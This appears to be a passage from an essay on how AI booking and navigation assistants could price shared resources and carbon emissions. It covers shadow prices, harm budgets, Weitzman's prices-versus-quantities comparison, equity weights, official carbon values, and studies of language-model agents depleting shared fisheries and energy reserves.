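Suppose 100 units of groundwater have to last for two periods. In each period, one more unit brings a benefit of 10 − 0.1*q* dollars, where *q* is the amount already used in that period. The first unit is worth nearly $10 and the hundredth almost nothing. Pumping is free, and the discount rate is 5% per period.

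If the water has no price, users pump until another unit is worth nothing to them, which takes all 100 units in the first period and yields a benefit of $500. But the last few units bring only cents now, and in the next period they would be worth nearly $10 each. Saving water keeps raising the total until the last unit used has the same discounted value in both periods:

10 − 0.1*q*₁ = (10 − 0.1*q*₂) / 1.05, where *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 100

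The solution is to use about 51 units now and 49 later, for a total benefit of $732. The last unit used now is worth about $4.88, which is the water's shadow price. If assistants subtract $4.88 for every unit, their users will take 51 units and leave the rest.

In the second period the price is $5.12, which is 5% higher. This follows Hotelling's rule, under which the price of a stock that doesn't grow and costs nothing to extract should rise at the discount rate. The price also depends on how scarce the stock is. If there were 200 units or more, everyone could use as much as they wanted in both periods, and the price would be zero.

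Regrowth affects the price in two opposite ways. A fish left in a lake can breed, so catching it now reduces the later stock by more than one fish. But regrowth also makes fish more plentiful later, which lowers the value of each one. If the units left over in the example grew by 10% before the second period, the two effects would almost cancel, and the price would be $4.87. The growth rate of a real fish stock also depends on its size. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and stops when the lake is full, so a catch does the most harm when the stock is already low.

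Measured shadow prices depend on how people use a stock. In *Measuring the value of groundwater and other forms of natural capital* (2016), Fenichel, Abbott and colleagues estimated prices for the groundwater under western Kansas, based on how farmers there actually pump. At those prices, Kansas lost about $110 million of groundwater wealth a year between 1996 and 2005. Likewise, if the neighbours would pump most of the water an assistant's users save, saving a unit is worth less than the two-period sum implies.

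### Language models that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether language-model agents preserve a stock when nobody gives them a price. In one simulation, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that maximum, so the agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The other simulations are equivalent games about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river.

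The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, and most models never did. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory about how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink lengthened survival by four months on average. So part of the problem was that the agents hadn't worked out what would happen to the stock if everyone fished as they did.

Those models are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4-turbo, which had succeeded in 40% of runs. It also found that how a resource is framed can change the agents' behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

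*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) measured how scarcity affects restraint. It put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users, which together needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and began half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply going. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone, but the agents couldn't talk to each other. They could cut their flexible demand or contribute spare energy to the reserve.

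The main test varied only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs per model.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models ran down the reserve whenever it refilled more slowly than they used it, and preserved it otherwise. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve was nearly empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents then had to buy electricity from the grid, and over 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run, so the agents were mostly reducing their own later supply.

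Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. Even selfish users would have preserved it if they had valued supply in each round at 95% of supply in the round before. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models planned poorly, didn't understand the refill rate or failed to coordinate. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't clearly improve the other two models' results.

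A shadow price is a plausible remedy, because it would include the later loss in the cost of each withdrawal. But the study tested no remedies, so nobody knows whether these models would have responded to one.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides some evidence on binding limits. Five agents in a similar fishery wrote laws as computer code and voted on them. Catch limits were the most common proposal, and 35% of them passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. With 40 runs in each group, the difference could still be due to chance after correcting for the study's other comparisons.

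When the lake could sustainably feed only four of the five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference, because a limit can divide the existing fish but not add more. It raised the share of successful runs from zero to 2.5%. Giving the agents a reserve of 100 units at the start raised that to 27.5%.

Competition between users can also undermine restraint. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for shared-resource games, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell. A likely reason is that an assistant in a group of 64 gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only a small part of the loss. A provider can remove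 that incentive among its own users by applying one price to all of them, though a user can still switch to a rival that doesn't.

### Finding the price that meets a cap

A harm budget is a cap on the total harm that all of one provider's assistants may cause in a period. It remains a proposal. The provider picks the total, and the price is whatever makes its assistants stay within it. To find that price, the provider can raise it when harm exceeds the cap and lower it otherwise:

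new price = old price + step × (total harm − cap)

If the result is negative, the price is zero. Suppose the cap is 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, the assistants' bookings caused 1,200 tonnes today, and the step is $0.05 for each excess tonne. If the price was $145 a tonne, it rises by 200 × $0.05, or $10, to $155. This is above flight B's break-even price of $150, so assistants that had been booking flight A will switch to B.

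How quickly the price settles depends on the step and on how strongly bookings respond. Suppose each extra dollar cuts emissions by 5 tonnes a day, which makes the right price $185. The table compares steps of $0.05 and $0.50.

| Day | Price, small step | Tonnes | Price, large step | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $145 | 1,200 | $145 | 1,200 |
| 2 | $155 | 1,150 | $245 | 700 |
| 3 | $162.50 | 1,113 | $95 | 1,450 |
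| 4 | $168.13 | 1,084 | $320 | 325 |

The small step closes a quarter of the remaining gap each day, while the large one overshoots by more each time. Busy weekends would also move the price needlessly, so a provider should compare the cap with an average over several weeks.

At the price that meets the cap, the assistants make every cut that costs users less than $185 a tonne and none that costs more. This keeps the total under 1,000 tonnes at the lowest possible cost to users, so the cap's shadow price is $185 a tonne.

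The rule works poorly when many users face the same choice. If a million people are choosing between flights A and B, they all take A when the price is just under $150 and all take B when it's just over. If the cap falls between the total harm in those two cases, the price moves back and forth around $150 and the total never matches the cap. The provider would have to hold the price at exactly $150, where the two flights score the same, and assign some users to each, as it did with the bridge and the ring road.

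### When a price can meet a budget in traffic

*Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) shows when a price per tonne of carbon can hold a city's traffic to an emissions budget. The answer isn't obvious because drivers' choices affect one another. In the model, the same carbon price applies on every road, and drivers choose the route with the lowest sum of travel time and carbon charge.

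If each route emits a fixed amount per trip, every physically achievable budget can be met by some price. If the travel time on each road also depends only on that road's traffic and doesn't fall as traffic grows, raising the price never raises total emissions, which supports the adjustment rule.

Both results can fail when emissions per car depend on traffic, as they do in a jam. Suppose emissions per car rise in proportion to traffic, at the same rate on two roads, and one road is always slower. Total emissions are lowest when the cars split evenly, but then the carbon charges are equal and every driver on the slow road wants to switch. A higher carbon price brings the split closer to even without reaching it, so no price can meet a budget equal to the minimum, though some price can meet any slightly looser budget. If emissions per car rise with the fourth power of traffic, the paper's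 formula implies that the budget may have to be up to about 2.15 times as large to guarantee that some price can meet it, which is also the upper limit on the price of anarchy for such roads.

In another of their examples, raising the price increases emissions. At a low price, two equal groups of drivers use separate routes, and each group emits 3.5 units. A third route takes longer but would emit only 2 units per group if few drivers used it. When the price rises enough, everybody moves to the third route, and the extra traffic raises emissions there to 4 units per group, so the total rises from 7 to 8. The adjustment rule would then raise the price again, which wouldn't move the drivers back to their original routes.

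The problem in that example is that drivers pay only for their own cars' emissions, not for the extra emissions they cause in other cars. If the charge covered both, the proof that a higher price can't raise emissions would apply again, provided each extra car on a road adds at least as much to total emissions as the one before. A provider that uses the adjustment rule on roads should therefore charge for marginal emissions, as a congestion toll charges for marginal delay.

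Griesbach and colleagues also simulated a carbon price on real road networks, using distance driven as a stand-in for emissions. In central Berlin, the price cut emissions by up to 4.2%, and the first small increases in price had the largest effect. Emissions could fall little further because every trip still took place by car. If a navigation provider set a cap 10% below current emissions, no price could meet it by changing routes alone, and the adjustment rule would keep raising the price forever.

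### Fixed prices and fixed budgets

If a provider knew exactly how much each cut would cost its users, a price and a budget could produce the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman compared them in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) for the case where costs are uncertain. A fixed price then leaves the amount of harm uncertain, and a fixed budget leaves the cost of the last cut uncertain. Treating marginal cost and marginal damage as straight lines, he showed that the expected advantage of the price is:

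advantage of price = *σ*² × (*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

Here *c* is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further cut costs than the one before. The slope of marginal damage is *d*, and *σ*² is the variance of the unexpected shift in marginal cost. The price does better than the budget when *d* is smaller than *c*, and worse when *d* is larger.

For carbon dioxide, *d* is close to zero, because a provider's 1,200th tonne in a day does practically the same damage as its first. In the 1,000-tonne cap example, each dollar on the price cut 5 tonnes, so *c* is $0.20. Suppose the damage is $185 a tonne, and cuts cost users $40 a tonne more than expected in busy seasons and $40 less in quiet ones. With a fixed price of $185, emissions are 1,200 tonnes a day in the busy season and 800 in the quiet one. With a fixed budget, emissions stay at 1,000 tonnes, but the price rises to $225 in the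 busy season, and users give up trips and conveniences worth more than the damage they avoid. By the formula, the fixed price is better by $4,000 a day.

On a road near capacity, marginal damage rises steeply because each extra car adds much more delay than the last. Suppose marginal damage rises by 3 cents with each car, diverting one more driver costs 1 cent more than diverting the last, and the cost of each diversion unexpectedly shifts up or down by $4. When diversions cost $4 more than expected, the ideal response is to let 100 more cars onto the road. A fixed toll lets on 400 more, while a fixed limit lets on no more. The formula gives −$1,600, which means the limit is better by that amount each rush hour.

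Weitzman's comparison assumes that nobody can revise the price or the budget once the costs become clear. A navigation provider that recalculates its toll every few minutes can avoid most of the $1,600 loss. A fishery manager has less room for error. If a bad month could push the stock below the level at which it collapses, marginal damage rises extremely steeply near that level, and a firm limit on the catch makes sense.

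Under Weitzman's formula, the wide variation in estimates of carbon damage isn't a reason to prefer a budget to a price. Uncertainty about damage doesn't appear in the formula, because errors about damage do the same expected harm under either method as long as they are unrelated to errors about cost. If a budget of 1,000 tonnes is based on a damage estimate of $185 per tonne and the true figure is $51, the budget is wrong, just as a price of $185 would be.

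### Growth and timing

A fixed carbon budget gets tighter as a provider grows. If the number of users doubles and the new ones behave like the old ones, the price that keeps emissions at 1,000 tonnes a day rises from $185 to $285. Yet many of the new users would have booked similar flights through another service, so global emissions may hardly have changed. Charging them $285 for a tonne that does $185 of damage makes them worse off for too little benefit and gives them a reason to return to the other service.

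A budget per user avoids this, because doubling the number of users doubles the total budget and the price stays at $185. A budget per booking would be a mistake, since the provider's allowance would grow with every extra trip it persuaded someone to take. But neither approach suits a stock with a physical limit. An aquifer doesn't refill faster when an assistant gains users, so its limit has to stay fixed, and rival providers have to agree on how to divide it.

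Budgets can also treat people differently depending on when they book. If the provider applies no price until the day's 1,000 tonnes are used up and then refuses further bookings, someone planning a weekend away can book in the morning while someone travelling to a funeral is turned down in the evening. A price that applies all day prevents that, but the adjustment rule still changes the price from day to day. In the example, Monday's user books flight A at $145 a tonne, and Tuesday's user books flight B at $155 a tonne and pays $15 more. A tonne of emissions does the same damage on both days, so the difference is arbitrary.

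Some price differences over time are justified. A toll should be higher at rush hour, and the price of groundwater in the two-period example should rise by 5%. For carbon, a provider can reduce arbitrary differences by setting the budget for a whole year and changing the price slowly, so that a quiet month makes up for a busy one.

Another option is to give every user an equal allowance to spend at any time. If users can't trade, one person may run out while another has plenty left, so the total cost is higher than it needs to be. Tradable credits solve that problem. Griesbach and colleagues show that when an authority issues a fixed number of credits and drivers trade them, the market price would also meet the budget if it were charged directly. Drivers who use few credits can sell the rest, which compensates them for taking slower routes in a way that an unpaid penalty can't.

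A provider can also combine a price with a budget. In 1976, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed that a mix of tradable permits and charges can do better than either alone and never has to do worse. A simple version for an assistant runs the adjustment rule but keeps the price between a floor and a ceiling. With a ceiling of $250, the provider that doubled in size would emit 1,350 tonnes a day instead of charging its users $285. A ceiling would also stop the price from rising forever when a cap is impossible to meet, as in the Berlin example. With a floor, assistants would keep avoiding emissions that are cheap to avoid, even on days when the provider was well within its budget.

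## Weighting harms to poorer or distant people

So far, a dollar of loss has counted the same whoever bears it. That works against poor people, because economists usually measure a harm by what its victims would pay to avoid it. Suppose floods threaten two homes. One owner earns $60,000 a year and would give up a month's income, or $5,000, to prevent the flood. The other earns $6,000 and would also give up a month's income, which is $500. Measured by willingness to pay, the second flood is a tenth as bad as the first.

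An equity weight corrects for this by multiplying each loss by a number that is larger for poorer victims:

weight = (reference income / victim's income)^*η*

The exponent *η* also appears in the Ramsey rule, where it measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If the reference income is $60,000, the poorer owner's weight is 10 at *η* = 1, which makes the two floods equally bad, at $5,000 each. At *η* = 1.5, the weight is about 32 and the poorer owner's loss counts for about $15,800. At *η* = 0, every weight is 1 and the floods count for $5,000 and $500.

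Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) give two separate reasons for using weights. First, people can't offer money they don't have, so willingness to pay may understate how much a poor person wants to avoid a harm. Second, a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, which matters even if both lose a dollar in cash.

### Whose income is the reference

Changing the reference income rescales every weight, and therefore the whole penalty. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, $30 of it to people who earn $60,000 and $20 to people who earn $6,000. A user who earns $60,000 is choosing between flights A and B, where B costs $15 more and emits 100 kg less carbon dioxide. The table uses *η* = 1 and applies the same weights to the user's $15. The world average is invented.

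| Reference income | Weighted damage per tonne | Weighted break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (the user's) | $230 | $150 |
| $12,000 (world average) | $46 | $30 |
| $6,000 (the poorer victims') | $23 | $15 |

The damage is above the break-even price in every row, so the assistant should book B in every case. Prest and colleagues compare the reference income to a choice of unit, which can't affect the result as long as every cost and benefit uses the same unit.

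An assistant could easily break that rule, because fares come in ordinary dollars. If it took the weighted price of $46 from the second row but left the fare unweighted, it would compare $46 with $150 and wrongly book A. That weighted price is lower than the unweighted $50. The simplest solution is to use the user's own income as the reference, so that the user's dollars have a weight of 1 and the fares need no adjustment.

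### Weighted estimates of the cost of carbon

Prest and colleagues added weights to GIVE, the model behind the unweighted $185 a tonne, with American income as the reference. At *η* = 1.4, the weighted cost ranges from $400 a tonne with a pure time preference of 1.5% to more than $1,300 with one of 0.1%. With *η* and time preference held fixed, adding the weights multiplied the cost by nearly 8.

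The effect is so large because the median American earns more than about 90% of the world's population, so most victims get a weight above 1. A country with a third of American income gets a weight of nearly 5. The result is also very sensitive to *η*. Values between 1 and 1.5 multiply the cost by roughly 4 to 10, and a value of 2 multiplies it by more than 25.

Without weights, a higher *η* lowers the carbon price, but when weights are applied, it also increases the weight on poor countries. As *η* rises from zero, the weighted cost falls at first and then climbs. Raising *η* to reduce the burden on the present generation could therefore increase the price instead.

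Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol point out in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* that the weights can even turn an apparent benefit into a cost. Suppose a tonne of emissions brings $5 of benefits to people who earn $60,000, perhaps through lower heating bills, and costs people who earn $6,000 $2. The unweighted sum is a gain of $3. With a weight of 10 on the poorer group, it becomes a loss of $15.

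Prest and colleagues calculated one weight per country, which probably makes their estimates too low. If half of a country's people earn $3,000 and half earn $9,000, the average income is $6,000 and the country's weight is 10 at *η* = 1. But the weights for the two groups are 20 and 6.7, so if both groups suffer equal losses, the average weight should be 13.3.

The value of *η* is less well supported. American officials chose 1.4 after reviewing evidence on people's aversion to risk and their preferences about time, among other things. But how much someone dislikes risking their own income doesn't determine how much a stranger's loss should count. A provider that uses these estimates should therefore show the result for several values of *η*.

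### Official practice in Germany and the United States

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended equity weights since 2007. Its current handbook, *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), values a tonne emitted in 2026 at €1,000 if the welfare of future generations counts as much as today's, and at €350 with a pure time preference of 1%. The agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2024) gave €880 and €300 for 2024. At either 2026 value, an assistant would book flight B even if B avoided only 60 kg.

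Eser and her co-authors justify the weights with an example about housing. When storms destroy homes, the financial loss is larger in a rich country because the buildings are worth more. But people in a poor country suffer at least as much, and often more because they lack insurance and government aid. The handbook's illustration weights damage ten times as heavily in a country with a tenth of the income, which corresponds to *η* = 1.

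The German values are calculated as though the whole world had Germany's average income. Umweltbundesamt's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* notes that the values also ignore income differences within Germany. They come from a version of GIVE with a different time preference and value for preventing a death, so the weights explain only part of the gap between €1,000 and $185.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget allowed equity weights in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on how federal agencies compare the costs and benefits of regulations. It suggested an *η* of 1.4, with median American income as the reference. Agencies didn't have to use weights, but any that did had to apply them to all costs and benefits, so they couldn't make the mistake of weighting the damage but not the fare. According to Prest and colleagues, the government had never used such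 weights in a cost–benefit analysis before.

In *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, Blomquist, one critic of the proposal, recommended basing the main estimate on conventional market values and estimating the effects on particular groups alongside it. Decision-makers could then see how much efficiency they would give up for a fairer distribution, which they cannot see from a single weighted total.

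The 2023 guidance is no longer in force. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. The office did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2023 version had applied to new proposals for less than a year. The 2003 version gives some attention to who gains and who loses, but Prest and colleagues report that past federal analyses often discussed this only qualitatively, if at all.

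### Whose time a toll saves

Income also affects the price of delay. In the bridge example, half of the drivers valued an hour at $30 and the other half at $10. Giving the bridge to the $30 drivers saved $10,000 a morning compared with a random split. Each $30 driver gained an average of 15 minutes, worth $7.50, while each $10 driver lost an average of 15 minutes, worth $2.50.

Suppose the $30 drivers value their time more because they earn three times as much. With their income as the reference and *η* = 1, each $10 driver's loss has a weight of 3 and counts as $7.50. The losses then equal the gains, so the $10,000 advantage disappears. At *η* = 1.5, each loss counts as about $13, so the random split is better.

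A real toll favours high earners in the same way, but it also raises money that can be shared, whereas an assistant's penalty raises none because nobody pays it. With a toll of $10, drivers who value their time at $30 an hour pay to cross the bridge and save half an hour compared with a morning with no toll, so each is $5 better off. Drivers who value their time at $10 an hour take the ring road and still spend an hour travelling, so they gain nothing from the toll itself. The toll raises $20,000, and if the city shares it equally among all 4,000 drivers, each gets $5.

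A provider that values everyone's time at $20 an hour has already corrected for income. If the value of time rises in proportion to income, an equity weight with *η* = 1 cancels the difference exactly, so every driver's hour counts equally. Adding equity weights to the flat $20 would correct for the same inequality twice. But the flat value also leaves out differences that have nothing to do with income. For example, a low-paid worker who will lose a shift by arriving late may need the bridge more than anyone else that morning.

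### The same penalty for a poorer user

A penalty that leads the assistant to book flight B costs the user $15. At *η* = 1, this takes three times as much welfare from someone who earns $20,000 as from someone who earns $60,000. Using each user's own income as the reference accounts for this difference. In the example where a tonne does $50 of unweighted damage, the price is about $77 a tonne for the user who earns $20,000, $230 for the one who earns $60,000 and $460 for one who earns $120,000. Since B's break-even price is $150 a tonne, the assistant books A for the first user and B for the other two.

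But charging users different prices raises the total cost of cutting emissions. The assistant would reject a cut that costs the poorest of these users $80 a tonne but accept one that costs the $60,000 user $200 a tonne. If the richer user paid the poorer one $100 to make the cut instead, both would be better off and emissions would be the same, but the assistant has no way to arrange that payment.

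It would also need to know everyone's income, which many users won't want to share. A provider could instead use its typical user's income as the reference for everybody, much as Germany uses a national average, but the price would then be too high for its poorest users. This still seems the better compromise for a provider that doesn't already know its users' incomes, especially if users can lower the price themselves.

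### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The main objection to equity weights is that they are a wasteful way to help poor people. With a weight of 10, an assistant would make its user spend $90 to spare a poorer person a $10 loss. Both people would be better off if the harm went ahead and the user gave the poorer person $50 in cash. On this view, an assistant should count everyone's dollars equally and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Conventional cost–benefit analysis relies on a similar idea, approving a project if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

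Prest and colleagues point out that, in practice, the winners rarely compensate the losers. Eser and colleagues accept that weights would be unnecessary if those who cause climate damage promptly compensated the victims, but consider this unrealistic across regions and generations. A traveller in Chicago and a farmer in Malawi pay taxes to different governments, and neither government will send the farmer $50 because the traveller chose a dirtier flight. So the assistant can only choose between a $90 cost to the traveller and a $10 loss to the farmer.

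So the objection is much stronger for congestion than for carbon dioxide. Drivers in one city usually live under the same government, which can tax some of them and support others. The cash transfer that would make weights unnecessary doesn't exist for victims abroad or people not yet born.

A critic could still say that anyone who accepts a weight of 10 should also send much more money to poor countries, which few people do. That is a fair challenge to the number, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 1, because many people think they owe more to those they harm than to those they could help.

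### Poverty, distance and nationality

A harm to a farmer in Malawi could count for less because the farmer is poor, far away or foreign. A provider should decide on each of these reasons separately.

Willingness to pay gives a lower value for harms to poorer people because they have less money to spend. Its best defence is that it respects the choices people would make for themselves. The owner who earns $6,000 would rather have $600 in cash than flood protection she values at $500, and an analyst shouldn't assume otherwise. That is a reason to measure her loss at $500, but $500 may still mean more to her than to someone with ten times her income. A provider can therefore accept her valuation and still apply a weight to it.

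Physical distance matters when it changes the amount of harm. Noise fades with distance, and a traffic jam delays only the people caught in it. The estimate of harm should already include those differences, so discounting for distance as well would count them twice. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so its effect on people doesn't depend on how far they live from where it was emitted. People often feel a stronger duty to their neighbours, but that seems to come from shared lives and institutions rather than physical distance. If two strangers each lose five minutes in the same jam, their delays should count equally, even if one lives next door to the user and the other lives 50 km away.

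Nationality is harder to dismiss. Prest and colleagues describe three ways for the American government to treat losses to people abroad: ignore them, count them dollar for dollar, or apply equity weights. In the example with $50 of damage per tonne, suppose everyone who earns $6,000 lives abroad and everyone who earns $60,000 lives in the user's country. For a user who earns $60,000, the three approaches then give prices of $30, $50 and $230 a tonne, and only the $230 price leads the assistant to book flight B.

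One reason for a government to ignore foreign losses is that it answers to its own citizens, who pay for its rules. But if every government did this, each country would disregard most of the climate damage it causes, and all of them could end up worse off. A company with users in many countries can't easily justify ignoring foreign losses in the same way, since it has no citizens to answer to. If it counted only the damage in each user's own country, it would need a separate price for every country, and the penalty would still omit most of the harm from its bookings.

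## Choosing among governments' carbon prices

A provider that does not want to choose its own carbon price can copy a government's. But one country may have several official values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, each for a different purpose. In Germany, the highest is about 18 times the lowest.

### Three kinds of official number

A market price is what emitters pay for each tonne, through a tax or through permits that companies trade under a cap. An appraisal value is the amount per tonne that officials use to judge whether a new road or a heating regulation is worth its cost, and nobody pays it. A damage estimate is the social cost of carbon. A government can use its damage estimate for appraisal, as the United States did until 2025, or base the appraisal value on the cost of meeting a climate target.

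The United Kingdom bases its carbon value on its emissions targets. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central figure of £273 a tonne for 2025, with a range of 50% either way. British companies pay about £41 a tonne for permits. In dollars, these are roughly $366 and $55, so flight A's extra 100 kg costs $36.60 at the central figure or $5.50 at the permit price. Flight B costs $15 more than A, so an assistant would book B if it used the central figure and A if it used the permit price.

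Both figures are valid. The permit price depends on how many permits the government issues and how badly certain industries need them, while the appraisal value reflects what it would take to meet the country's climate targets. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes a separate series for estimating what permits will cost, *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025* (2026).

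The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) explains the higher number. Officials started from models of how the world could limit warming to 1.5 degrees and took the median carbon price for 2040, which was £326. They assumed the value grows by 1.5% a year. Working back to 2025 at that rate gives about £261, and adjusting for inflation raises that to roughly £273. The official value depends heavily on the choice of model. The government's own model put the 2040 price at £576, which would have made every value about 77% higher.

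The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists these market prices for 2026:

| System | Price per tonne | In US dollars | Share of the area's emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, permits | €73 | $85 | 36% |
| United Kingdom, permits | £41 | $55 | 25% |
| Germany, mainly heating and transport fuels | €55 | $64 | 42% |
| Canada, federal system for industry | C$95 | $68 | 3% |
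| China, national permits | RMB 80 | $12 | 52% |
| United States, federal | none | – | – |
| California, permits | $29 | $29 | 76% |
| Washington State, permits | $65 | $65 | 71% |

The Canadian share is small because many provinces run their own systems for industry, most of which charge the same C$95. Worldwide, the average price is nearly $21 a tonne and just over 29% of emissions face a direct price, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

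Every price in the table is below flight B's break-even price of $150, so an assistant that used any of them would book flight A. Of the 87 systems in operation, only those in Norway, Uruguay and Sweden have a main price above $150. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* gives $226 to $385 as the range of 2030 prices consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

Market prices also move for reasons unrelated to the damage emissions cause. An EU permit traded at €72.85, or about $85, on 10 April 2026, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease*. The Tribune's *BofA sees EU carbon prices rising to USD 112/tonne* reports Bank of America's forecast that the price could reach €100 this winter. The war in Iran has made gas expensive, so power companies are burning more coal, which requires more permits. The bank expects the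 price to fall below €80 (about $90) in late 2027.

Suppose a third flight costs $10 more than A and emits 100 kg less, so its break-even price is $100 a tonne. If the forecast is right, an assistant that tracks the EU price would have rejected that flight in April, would book it this winter with the carbon price at $112 a tonne, and would reject it again in late 2027, although the damage from the flight would be practically the same each time.

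Governments also change these systems. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* notes that Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025. British power plants pay an £18 levy on top of their permits, but GMK Center's *European carbon prices have reached €74–76 per ton* reports that the government will end it in April 2028. Euronews' *ETS splits EU leaders and tests bloc's climate goals* (2026) reports that EU leaders were divided in October 2026 over the future of their permit system.

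### The American reversals

The American federal number has swung much more than permit prices have, even though it was an estimate of damage. Lisa Friedman of the *New York Times* reports that it was $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden.

On 5 May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) instructs them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, and normally to count only effects within the United States. He says that even agencies that quantify emissions because of court rulings should not put a dollar value on them, and he expects cases that need one to be "few to none".

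An assistant that had tracked the federal number, treating its withdrawal as a price of zero, would have handled the same two flights like this:

| Period | Federal value per tonne | Cost of A's extra 100 kg | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $42 | $4.20 | A |
| Trump, first term | under $5 | under $0.50 | A |
| Biden | $190 | $19 | B |
| Since May 2025 | none | $0 | A |

Better climate and damage models can justify part of the rise to $190, which is close to GIVE's $185, but no comparable discovery explains the fall to zero. Clark's reason is that the damage is too uncertain to express in dollars, which is different from finding no damage. Friedman quotes the economist Michael Greenstone, who replied that a policy can assume climate change has no impacts, "but that does not make it so".

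In February 2026, the Trump administration also repealed the endangerment finding, the government's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) explains that the finding had created a legal duty to regulate those gases. The finding did not set a carbon price, but its repeal matters here because Clark's memo still allows any analysis the law requires, and the law now requires less. The repeal faces court challenges that could take years.

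The Environmental Protection Agency defends the repeal mainly by arguing that it lacks the legal authority to regulate greenhouse gases. It dropped a plan to rely on a report that disputed mainstream climate science. It also argues that regulation is futile because eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would change global temperature by less than the margin of error, a standard by which no flight booking could matter either.

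### Counting only damage at home

The US figure fell to under $5 in Trump's first term mainly because the government used higher discount rates and counted only damage inside the United States. Agarwala and Tol describe this national social cost of carbon as the harm a country does to itself. It is much lower than the global figure because most of the damage from any one country's emissions falls on other countries.

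*National social cost of carbon* (Hwang and Tol, 2025) estimates this cost for 198 countries. The table shows how the estimates vary with pure time preference.

| Damage per tonne of carbon dioxide | Time preference of 3% | Time preference of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 198 countries | $8.40 | $33.50 |
| China | $3.90 | $9.70 |
| Russia | $1.80 | $3.80 |
| United States | $1.20 | $3.80 |

The United States bears 14% of the total in the first column and 11% in the second. Applying those shares to Obama's $42 gives $4.80 to $6, so counting only domestic damages could account for nearly all of the drop. Applying them to GIVE's $185 gives $21 to $26, and at those prices the assistant books flight A.

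These dollar figures are lower than most in the literature and depend heavily on the model. With other damage functions, Hwang and Tol's global total ranges from $1.10 to $189 a tonne. The shares are probably more useful than the levels, although they also vary with the assumptions.

In the 3% case, India's national cost is negative because the benefit of carbon dioxide to its crops outweighs the harm from its other effects. An assistant that used national damages would therefore count emissions as a benefit when acting for a user in Delhi. If flights A and B cost the same, it would book A because A emits more.

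Even where the national figures are positive, using them as carbon prices would be poor policy. If every country charged only for the damage it suffers itself, a Chinese emitter would pay $3.90 and an American one $1.20 for a tonne that does $8.40 of damage worldwide.

### Rules for an assistant with users in many countries

Suppose a British, a German and an American traveller in London ask the same assistant for the same trip to New York, and the options are flights A and B. The official carbon value is $366 a tonne for Britain and $407 for Germany (€350, the lower of its environment agency's two figures). The United States has none, so the assistant uses zero.

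| Source of the price | British user | German user | American user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit price in the user's country | A ($55) | A ($85) | A (none) |
| Official value in the user's country | B ($366) | B ($407) | A (none) |
| Official value at the departure airport | B ($366) | B ($366) | B ($366) |
| One global value | B ($185) | B ($185) | B ($185) |
| Average of the three official values | B ($258) | B ($258) | B ($258) |

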